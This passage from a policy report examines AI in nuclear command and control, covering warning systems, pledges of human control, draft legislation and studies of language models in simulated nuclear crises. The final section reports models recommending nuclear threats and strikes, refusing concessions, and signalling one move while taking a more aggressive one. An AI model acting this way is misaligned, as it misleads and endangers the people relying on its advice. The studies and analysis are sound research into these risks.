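Correll supports adding non-traditional sensors to the warning system, and told the Senate in October 2025 that this would make warnings more accurate. It would if the new data provided a separate check. But if one program merged all the data into a single confidence score, officers could have less independent evidence than before, even with more sensors.

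AI could still make alerts much more reliable. If better software cut the satellite's false alarms from 10,000 to 1,000 without missing more attacks, an alert would imply a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. Agahi points out, however, that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that software may lack. In a severe crisis, an attack might be under way during 1 in 1,000 checks, and an alert from the original satellite system would then imply a chance of about 50 per cent. An officer who sees only a confidence score cannot tell whether it was calculated for a crisis or for calmer times. The 99.9 per cent figure from 1960 may have been misleading for a similar reason, if it measured how rarely the radar made mistakes and did not account for how unlikely an attack was.

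Warning systems also miss launches. In October 2026 Ukraine said it had stopped receiving American warnings of Russian ballistic missiles, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed a "software error", according to Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*, a Vietnamese news report. It is not known whether AI played any part. American intelligence officials also conceded that their sensors had missed Russian launches before. Software that rejects more false alarms could also reject more real attacks.

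### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout" nuclear command and control, but that a president must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects large benefits for early warning, and Vaddi has suggested these could include more time for the president.

Software that assesses warnings faster gives the president more time to decide only if planners and rivals do not use up the time saved. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to assess the warning, and sending a launch order takes 5, which leaves the president 15 minutes. Software that halves the assessment time gives the president 20. But the extra five minutes disappear if planners expect the faster assessment and schedule another briefing, or if the rival moves missiles closer.

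Isabelle Williams raises a related problem in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. If AI speeds up events so much that leaders must rely on AI to keep up, it is unclear what human control still means. The president could nominally have 20 minutes to decide but no way to question the assessment in that time. The quality of human checking matters because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too readily.

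Dependable communications can relieve this pressure without speeding anything up, because a president who expects to be able to give orders after an attack does not have to act on an uncertain warning. AI that spots intruders in the command network would therefore strengthen deterrence by making retaliation both more certain and less urgent. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that two years of dedicated funding had greatly improved the protection of the network, but that modernisers could not treat cybersecurity as an afterthought.

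The same network becomes harder to defend if officials add a lot of new software to it. An intruder could plant false data in a warning or planning tool and mislead the people who use it, without having to cut off communications. Vaddi thinks scholars may have focused too much on this danger, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. McGuire notes that AI can also detect fakes. These arguments are reasonable for tools that only summarise reports, but they weaken as commanders connect more tools to live data.

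### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear states hide part of their arsenals so that some weapons would survive a first strike. Russia and China move missiles on trucks, and the five longest-established nuclear powers all keep some at sea. AI could help a rival find these weapons by searching satellite images, radio signals and underwater recordings for faint traces. Shanahan calls the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing", The New Republic reports.

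Small improvements in tracking could matter a great deal. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If AI raised the probability to 98 per cent, an average of one would survive. The rival would still have only a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 50, so a first strike would remain extremely risky. But the launchers' owner would not know how good the rival's software was, and might assume the worst and keep missiles on higher alert, build more of them or let local commanders launch.

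American planners have reasons to want conventional drones that can find and attack mobile launchers. Vaddi explains that if the location of a launcher in a forest is slightly out of date, the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. A conventional drone already circling nearby could destroy it instead, so the United States might eventually need fewer nuclear weapons. In his scenario, a president approves a general plan, and autonomous weapons then attack individual launchers without further approval. A rival could find these weapons more threatening than nuclear ones, because an American president might be more willing to use them.

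McGuire doubts that any navy can count on hiding vessels as large as submarines for the next 5 to 10 years, because AI can pick them out of the noise with much less signal. Vaddi does not think the oceans will become transparent soon, but he says even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. McGuire would keep building the new Columbia-class submarines but plan for the possibility that they become vulnerable.

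AI's ability to find submarines depends mainly on what sensors record, because it can separate a submarine's faint sound or wake from background noise only if a sensor was close enough to capture it. Detection would also have to be almost continuous, since a submarine located a day earlier may have moved hundreds of kilometres. Navies would need to find out how far away existing sensors can detect their quietest submarines and how many sensors a rival would need to cover a patrol area, and they keep the answers secret. AI can also help the submarines, for example by choosing routes that avoid known sensors.

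The United States has conflicting interests. In peacetime it wants other nuclear states to feel secure enough not to fire early, but if a nuclear war began, it would want to be able to destroy their remaining weapons. Vaddi therefore doubts that Washington would give up an advantage in detection.

### Attacking missiles before launch

"Left of launch" operations are attempts to stop a missile before it takes off. The name comes from a timeline, on which events before the launch lie to its left. The operations include cyberattacks on launch systems, sabotage of parts and, in more recent usage, air or missile strikes on launchers. An attacker could use AI to locate the launchers and detect when their crews are preparing to fire.

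The New Republic traces the first public use of the term "left of launch" to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. They wanted cheaper and more sustainable missile defence, including ways of stopping missiles without explosives. The magazine credits such methods with disrupting North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration, though missile tests also fail without interference. A review under the first Trump administration later added attacks on launchers to missile defence policy, alongside interceptors and protective measures such as hardening targets. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this was no longer traditional deterrence but a first-strike capability.

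Supporters argue that destroying missiles on the ground leaves fewer to shoot down with interceptors, which are expensive and scarce. Against a state with only a few missiles, the ability to stop a launch might also deter by denial.

An attacker that wants to disable the other side's missiles by hacking them has to act while they are still on the ground, when it cannot be certain that they will be launched. The missiles' owner knows this, so if its technicians find foreign code in a launch computer, they may be unable to tell whether the intruder wants to spy or to disable the missiles. The longer its leaders wait to find out, the more missiles they might lose.

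Invented figures show how this affects the decision to fire. Suppose a leader assigns 60 units of harm to a nuclear war that begins with the country's own launch, 100 units to a war in which the country waits and loses most of its missiles, and none to waiting when no attack comes. Firing looks better once the leader thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If most of the missiles would survive an attack, the harm from waiting and being attacked might be only 65 units, and the threshold would rise to 92 per cent. In the earlier example, a satellite and an independent radar both report an attack, which makes an attack 91 per cent likely. The leader would then fire if the missiles were vulnerable but wait if most of them would survive.

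A false prediction could also prompt the side with the better software to attack. Rhombus made about 32,000 predictions with its Ambient product in 2023, and about 25,000 of them, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure does not measure how well the software predicts a nuclear launch, because software that is right about thousands of routine events could still be wrong nearly every time it predicts a rare one.

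Better intelligence can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials credit their software with helping to calm a dispute between India and Pakistan. They say it picked out movements at Pakistani bases that an observer might have misread as preparations for nuclear use. This is the company's own account, and the public cannot check what either government would have done without the software. The example still illustrates how AI can strengthen deterrence, by reassuring a government rather than helping it disarm a rival.

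### Perimeter and the case for an American version

The Soviet Union feared a disarming strike and built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system that entered service in the 1980s. By most accounts, the leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the general staff had failed, launch authority would pass to a small team in a protected bunker. The team could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether Perimeter could also work without the team.

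Perimeter may have made an early launch less likely. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is dead can wait when a warning looks doubtful. But the Soviet government did not announce the system, which limited its value as a deterrent.

McGuire opposes an American version of Russia's automatic system, such as the AI "dead hand" that some experts want. In his view, Russia has such a system because its leaders do not trust their people to carry out a launch order and worry about what would happen if an attack killed the leadership. The United States expects its crews to obey, trains them to do so and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. Automating the chain of command, he argues, would therefore add substantial risk for little benefit.

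McGuire's conclusion holds up well, although his account of Russian motives is hard to verify and advocates of automation worry about broken communications as well as disobedient crews. If the existing American system had a 95 per cent chance of retaliating after a surprise attack on Washington, perfect automation could add only five percentage points, which would be unlikely to deter an enemy willing to accept a 95 per cent chance of destruction. A fault in an automatic system could also start a war that nobody intended. Where communications are the weak point, the government could build more links and protect them better without letting software decide whether to retaliate.

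McGuire's rebuttal, like Orlando's case against a dead hand, is less persuasive for more vulnerable states. India and Pakistan would have much less warning of an attack by each other than the United States would have of a Russian attack. Their governments could reduce the temptation to automate by making some of their weapons harder to find.

### What an AI-informed fail-safe review would check

Nuclear fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear state to conduct them with AI in mind. She argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately.

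Reviewers would first have to list where AI is used. Williams notes that it already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so a review confined to launch equipment would miss much of what shapes a leader's decision. For each alert that could reach the president, reviewers could trace the data back to the sensors and record every program it passed through. If one model combines satellite and radar data before an officer sees them, the second source may not be independent confirmation of the first.

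They could then feed the system unfamiliar but harmless data, like the radar echoes from the Moon that caused a false alarm in 1960, and see whether it raises an alarm. They would need to repeat the test after each major software update. To find out whether human judgment is still central, they could run exercises in which the AI is wrong and measure how long officers take to notice, how often they object and how much time the president has left to decide. They could also run an exercise with the AI switched off. If officers can no longer assess a warning without it, nuclear command and control has come to depend on software that can fail.

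It also matters who reviews these systems. Correll promised the Senate end-to-end testing of the warning system, but Strategic Command would be checking a system it is responsible for. Williams observes that the people who build frontier AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A competent review team would need both kinds of expertise, security clearances, and enough independence to recommend removing a system that commanders like.

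A state can carry out such a review without revealing secrets to a rival or waiting for a treaty. It could find that its warnings depend on a single model, or that its officers have stopped questioning that model. But the review would not cover the rival's warning software, which could produce an equally dangerous false alarm.

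## What the promise of human control over nuclear launch covers

The five oldest nuclear powers have all said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but their promises differ. China's covers only the decision to use the weapons. The United States, Britain and France have also promised human involvement in the advice that comes before the decision and in the orders that follow it. Most of the AI is used in preparing that advice. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission of deterring attacks, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

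### The wording since 2022

In 2021 a national commission on AI recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a public US pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. Pentagon officials found the suggestion odd. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish to fry".

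In that review the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The same year, Britain and France made a similar promise in a joint paper with the United States, committing to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The State Department put nearly the same sentence into its 2023 draft of the Political Declaration on military AI, but the current version leaves it out.

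China's statement is much shorter. After Presidents Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then at the White House, considers the matching sentences a diplomatic win but "wouldn't call it an agreement".

In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should leave intact the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. Having a human on the loop, who supervises a machine and lets it proceed by not stopping it, would therefore not satisfy the principle.

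UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, urges nuclear states that have not yet done so to publish policies on command systems that contain AI. The policies should affirm that these systems will "remain subject to human control and oversight" and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution does not bind states.

The spring 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, but individual governments stated their positions in national reports. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use. Russia reported that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its top leaders, and called this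 approach "an immutable constant".

Russia's wording is broad and commits it to little. A decisive human role still leaves room for automation, and Russia did not say which steps need a person. Perimeter, its partly automatic retaliation system, would fit the description as long as a team in a bunker makes the final choice. Kimball's collection of official statements includes none from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but it is a set of examples and may not be complete.

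| Statement | Advice before the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review, 2022 | Human in the loop for critical actions | The president's | Human in the loop for critical actions |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control of critical actions | A "sovereign" decision | Human control of critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
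| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Not covered by this principle | The president's | Positive human actions |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human oversight of the system | No autonomous initiation | Human oversight of the system |
| Russian report, 2026 | "Decisive role", steps unspecified | "Decisive role" | "Decisive role" |
| US report, 2026 | Human in the loop | The president's | Human in the loop |

### Whether the American promise outlived NSM-25

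When President Trump repealed NSM-25 and its framework in June 2026, he cancelled the ban on removing people from nuclear decisions. That ban had made the promise of human control binding on agencies.

The promise appears to have survived. A president cannot cancel a statute by memorandum, so the policy in the fiscal 2025 act still stands. Trump's administration repeated the promise to the NPT conference shortly before the repeal, and Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command said in June that he would keep a human in the loop. But the principle in the statute concerns the execution of a president's decision. For warnings and advice, officials have a declared policy but no published rule on how an agency should follow it.

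The policy's wording has also changed slightly. The 2022 review required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing the president, while the 2026 report requires one for "informing" the president. The new wording could be stricter, because it no longer exempts steps considered non-critical, or looser, because one officer at the end of a long automated process might satisfy it. The administration has not publicly explained which it means.

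### What a president can decide after software has narrowed the choice

Suppose the designers of planning software have it rank 200 possible responses to an attack by how many enemy missiles each would destroy, and show the president the top three. Waiting for more information would destroy none, so it ranks last and the president never sees it. The president then chooses freely among three ways of launching. This satisfies the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision.

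Drawing up the options is surely critical to informing the president, so the 2022 American wording would require a person in the loop there too. But a planner who approved the three final options without looking at the other 197 might still meet the requirement. The text does not define "critical" or require the person to understand what the software left out. Kimball warns that a president with little time to act could receive such a menu of "adaptive targeting" responses. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) finds that none of the main initiatives adequately addresses the new paths to escalation that decision-support software creates.

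It is also unclear how long the promise lasts once a war has begun. McGuire insists on a human decision only for the first nuclear use. After that, he told ChinaTalk, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including later ones about nuclear use. The 2022 review leaves less room for this, because it applies "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Covering the end matters because a president who wants to stop a war needs people who can call off the next strike. The Biden–Xi sentence refers to "the decision", which could mean the first launch or every launch.

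The promise also leaves a gap for uncrewed weapons, because a person could order the launch of a nuclear-armed drone that then chose its own target. Vaddi says that US nuclear delivery systems have no such autonomy. McGuire would draw a "bright line" against fully autonomous ones, since they would add little military value to existing missiles and crewed weapons. American officials have long worried that Poseidon, an uncrewed Russian weapon, could start a war by accident.

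None of the statements covers conventional weapons that threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Kimball thinks autonomous weapons that attacked nuclear sites could provoke nuclear retaliation. Both sides would have kept the promise in such a war, because humans would have controlled every nuclear launch.

### The Senate's ban and Gillibrand's

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that, according to Liang, would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would put part of the promise into law. Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023.

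The ban may still allow software to recommend a launch. The committee took most of its language from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes as prohibiting AI from "making the decision" to launch. But a lawyer could also read "use for a decision" to include advice, which would make the ban very broad.

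Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further by barring the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets" for nuclear weapons or "the execution of launching or detonating" one. Unlike the committee's clause, this ban does not mention the decision to launch. Another section of the bill covers that decision less firmly, by making it Pentagon policy that AI may not substitute for human judgment in decisions involving the use of force. Combining the ban with the committee's clause would close the gap.

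Gillibrand's office calls her nuclear provision an "absolute prohibition", but the bill also lists the same nuclear uses among the "high-consequence" applications that a senior official must approve before deployment. The bill is better read as barring the official from approving these uses, since nothing in the approval process lifts the ban. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the nuclear uses from the list.

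"Selection of targets" is harder to interpret. If software picks 40 missile silos out of 60, it has plainly selected them. But if it estimates which silos are empty and an officer then picks 40, the officer has arguably done the selecting, even by following every estimate. For conventional strikes, Gillibrand's bill refers to AI "in support of" targeting decisions, including "target recommendation". The nuclear ban doesn't have this wording, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it allows recommendations. Her bill also explicitly protects the use of AI to defend military networks against hackers, which would include the networks that carry nuclear orders.

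The software Vaddi described tracks targets that other weapons have already destroyed. In the confusion of a nuclear war, it could keep the president from striking them again. Kimball would still ban AI from target selection, both in advance planning and during a war. His position is easier to defend for advance planning, where officers have months to check a target list by hand. During a war they might have minutes, and a ban could then lead to more nuclear strikes as well as fewer software errors.

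Congress had apparently not agreed on a final act by early December 2026, so neither version was law. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version on 14 July because of the Iran war and the level of spending. The House passed its bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Liang describes the House committee's AI provisions as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon than the Senate's, so the launch ban could be dropped when the two chambers negotiate. In mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain.

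The ban itself has not been the obstacle to passing the act. Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS that limits on military AI would not have been in the committee's starting text if they were controversial. She and Gillibrand later voted against the whole draft, which the committee approved 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). If the act fails this year, supporters of a ban will be in a stronger position in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the launch clause, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

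### Why rivals cannot check the promise

Satellites can count missile launchers. Kimball estimates that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers and that China has about 550, including empty silos, and argues that states could monitor a freeze at these levels from a distance. Satellite images cannot show whether a launch order came from a person, because a missile under human control looks the same as one that software can fire. A government could also switch from one arrangement to the other by changing the software.

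Inspectors inside a command centre would learn more, but no nuclear state would want to let them in. To show that software cannot issue a launch order, a government would have to reveal how orders travel, which would help a rival block or forge them. The inspectors could also confirm only what they saw that day. Outsiders may know little even about old systems, and accounts still differ on whether Perimeter needs a human team about 40 years after it entered service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that states may have no means of verifying each other's human control.

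A government may struggle to check even its own compliance. Shanahan writes that no existing model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Exercises help, but an officer who questions a computer's output in an exercise may defer to it when missiles seem to be incoming.

Verification matters less for the launch decision than for the advice before it. A state that automates retaliation to deter its enemies has a reason to tell them, because a threat can only deter those who know about it. It therefore gains less from breaking the promise in secret, although a frightened government might still want a hidden system as insurance. Warning and planning software is useful to its owner even if no rival knows about it, so states have more reason to interpret the promise loosely in this area, where its wording is also weakest.

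### Making the promise operational

Kimball objects that the nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or held sustained discussions about how each would put human control into practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for security agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards.

Shared definitions of human control would not ensure compliance, but they would be a sensible start because governments can discuss them without disclosing their systems. Governments could say whether each of a few cases breaks the promise: software that removes the option of waiting, an officer who must approve an alert within ten seconds, or a team that launches on orders its leaders gave before they died. If Russia considered the third case human control and the United States did not, both would learn that they had promised different things.

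Rivals would learn from notifications what a state has installed. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI in their command systems, and on the precautions they take, to a standing group of government experts. Even a short report could be useful, such as one disclosing that software now combines satellite and radar data but that officers still see both separately. Governments will be reluctant to give more detail, since a description of a warning system can help an attacker fool it. Kimball also suggests independent audits. These would work best inside each country, with auditors who have security clearances, but they would reassure a rival only as far as it trusted the auditors.

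A minimum decision time would be impossible to guarantee when a missile arrives quickly. A rule giving the president ten minutes would work in the earlier example of a 30-minute missile flight, which left the president 15 minutes. But if a submarine fires from nearby and the missile arrives in 12 minutes, assessing the warning and sending the order would leave the president no time to decide. A state that intends to launch before impact would then have to break the rule or abandon its plan. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation addresses the underlying problem, because a president who can wait out an attack has time to question the software. The proposal would be much harder to adopt for states whose weapons might not survive an attack.

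Kimball also proposes building "firebreaks" into command systems, which would automatically block nuclear escalation that no human has approved. He wants warning software to remain physically disconnected from launch authority. A physical gap is easier to inspect than code, at least for a country's own reviewers, and an intruder cannot remove it with a software update. However, a firebreak that stopped a genuine order would weaken second-strike capability. Vaddi explains that nuclear engineers want a weapon always to work when a leader authorises it and never otherwise. They would therefore have to test a firebreak against both requirements.

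That shared aim makes fail-safe practice the most promising subject for an exchange between rivals. Vaddi says all the nuclear-weapon states now try to build such controls into their weapons. Each state could explain how it tests whether officers notice a false AI warning, while keeping its own officers' results secret. A rival that learned a better test would be less likely to launch by mistake, which would benefit every country its missiles can reach. The exchange would be useful even though it would not prove compliance. The Senate committee has asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's efforts to engage Russia and China on nuclear risk reduction, and AI would fit into those efforts.

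### Whether the promise changes anything

Sceptics think governments have promised not to do something they never wanted to do. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, and that AI makes war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of events. A War on the Rocks article similarly argues that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI seizes control of the weapons, "does little to reduce the real risks" of unintended launches. McGuire's account of Pentagon officials in 2021 wondering why anyone would use AI for a launch decision supports the sceptics, since those officials were not giving up a plan to do so.

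There are two good arguments that the promise is useful. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that China's 2024 statement was a valuable first step, though much work remained. McGuire adds that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. A shared statement gives American diplomats a basis for asking questions, such as how China keeps people in control of its warning centres, even if Beijing does not answer.

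The other reply is that a promise can be easy to keep today and become hard to keep later. If missiles get faster or software becomes better than officers at judging warnings, commanders will have more reason to automate. Officials who oppose automation could then point to a commitment their government made before it was tempting to automate. The commitment would be more useful in a statute than in a posture review, which a president can rewrite.

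The sceptics are right about the launch decision in the near term, but their argument does not fit the 2022 American wording, which also covers "informing" that decision. If the Pentagon took that word seriously, it could not let an automated alert reach the president until a person had checked it, even when skipping the check would save time. That would restrict systems the armed forces want. No government appears, from the public record, to have changed or rejected a warning or planning tool because of its promise, and one such case would be better evidence than another declaration.

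## How AI models act in simulated crises and whether people correct them

A government can keep its promise of human control over nuclear launch and still let AI models advise the people in control. Whether that is safe depends on what the models recommend and whether those people notice bad advice. In simulated crises, models have often chosen to escalate, but their choices vary widely with the model, the wording and the rules of the game. Experiments suggest that trained people seldom follow wrong advice if they can check it against something they can see, but a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike can rarely be checked so easily.

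### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which have all since been succeeded by newer models. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

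On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action had a score hidden from the models, from -95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first nuclear strike at 450. The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

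Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, which included even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was accidental.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two:

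| Model | Reached the level of nuclear use | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by accident |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return their forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of nuclear use.

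GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it rarely reached the level of nuclear use and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games.

### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Most headlines about the study used the 95 per cent figure, but not always for the same thing. The King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signals and threats. Payne's paper applies it to nuclear use, which it defines as any action scoring 450 or more. That definition is too broad because it includes two threats that score above 450, one to destroy major cities and one that gives the enemy a last chance before a strategic strike. According to Payne, models made such threats three times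 when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. If no nuclear strike followed in any of those games, the share with actual nuclear use would be about 81 per cent.

The accident rule also inflated the results. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before the model could react. Payne concedes this but elsewhere wrongly cites the two wars as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate to all-out war.

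According to the post, even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the level of nuclear use in at most 11 per cent of its moves. This is compatible with the 95 per cent figure because an average game had about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move independently had a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one such move. The figure per move is the better guide for an adviser who answers a single question, but the figure per game matters more if leaders consult the adviser many times in a long crisis, since a single nuclear strike could be enough to start a nuclear war.

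### Why the models escalated

The models mostly justified escalation by citing the need to look strong. Claude, playing a declining power, wrote that it could not "afford to appear weak" because other rivals were watching. In every game about a shift in power between the two states, models argued that they had to act before the chance passed. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool for keeping opponents off balance. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but most of its nuclear-level moves went further than it had announced.

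Some of these reasons came directly from the instructions. Payne had told the models that rivals were watching and that the opportunity might not come again. He had also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, he told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in that scenario. A human player who believed the briefing might have done the same.

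The rules also discouraged concessions. A player who conceded could lose territory and gained nothing, since the game did not award points for saving lives or keeping peace. The models' refusal to concede may therefore show that they understood how to win.

Payne responds that identical instructions produced very different behaviour. In a dispute that tested each side's reliability as an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, whereas Claude and Gemini soon escalated to threatening cities. This is good evidence that the models differ in their readiness to escalate, but it doesn't show that any of them would be as aggressive under rules that rewarded a settlement.

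The effect of deadlines is also less certain than GPT-5.2's reversal suggests. Payne never ran the same scenario with and without a deadline, and the scenarios with deadlines included the most alarming ones, such as the imminent first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadline probably had some effect of its own, because GPT-5.2 still reached the level of nuclear use in both games of a deadline scenario that concerned only mining rights. Two games are little evidence, though, and it would be easy to repeat them without the deadline.

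### How the wording changes the advice

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model a single question than to have it play out a whole war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave 151 short scenarios to eight American and Chinese models. Half concerned escalation, and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers swapped different real countries into the same scenario, varied some of the wording, and asked each question five times with the answer options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

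In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

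Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This could reflect bias or sound strategy for a weak state, and Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between the two. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike.

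The models also gave inconsistent answers. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. For a third of the questions, no answer came up more than three times out of five. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation with a plausible rationale and would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

Even an instruction with no strategic content can change a model's choice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. Four models, including GPT-5.2, launched in all 30 English runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched.

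Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. The prompt never mentioned civilians or morality, but the model often brought them up in Japanese. It did so less often in English, where it launched in 8 per cent of the runs in which it raised them and 65 per cent of the rest. Touchent cautions that this does not prove that the moral language caused the restraint.

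These launch rates are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real strike, because Touchent made the prompt deliberately amoral and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. But they show that testing a model in only one language, or with only one set of instructions, can miss most of what it might do. An agency that approved Claude Sonnet 4.6 after testing it in Japanese could have found it far more aggressive in English.

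### The earlier games and a simple remedy

Payne's study built on two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from -2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three starting scenarios ten times per model. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback about its answers, escalated the most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, and most of the models rarely chose violent or nuclear actions.

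Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether experts would be slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

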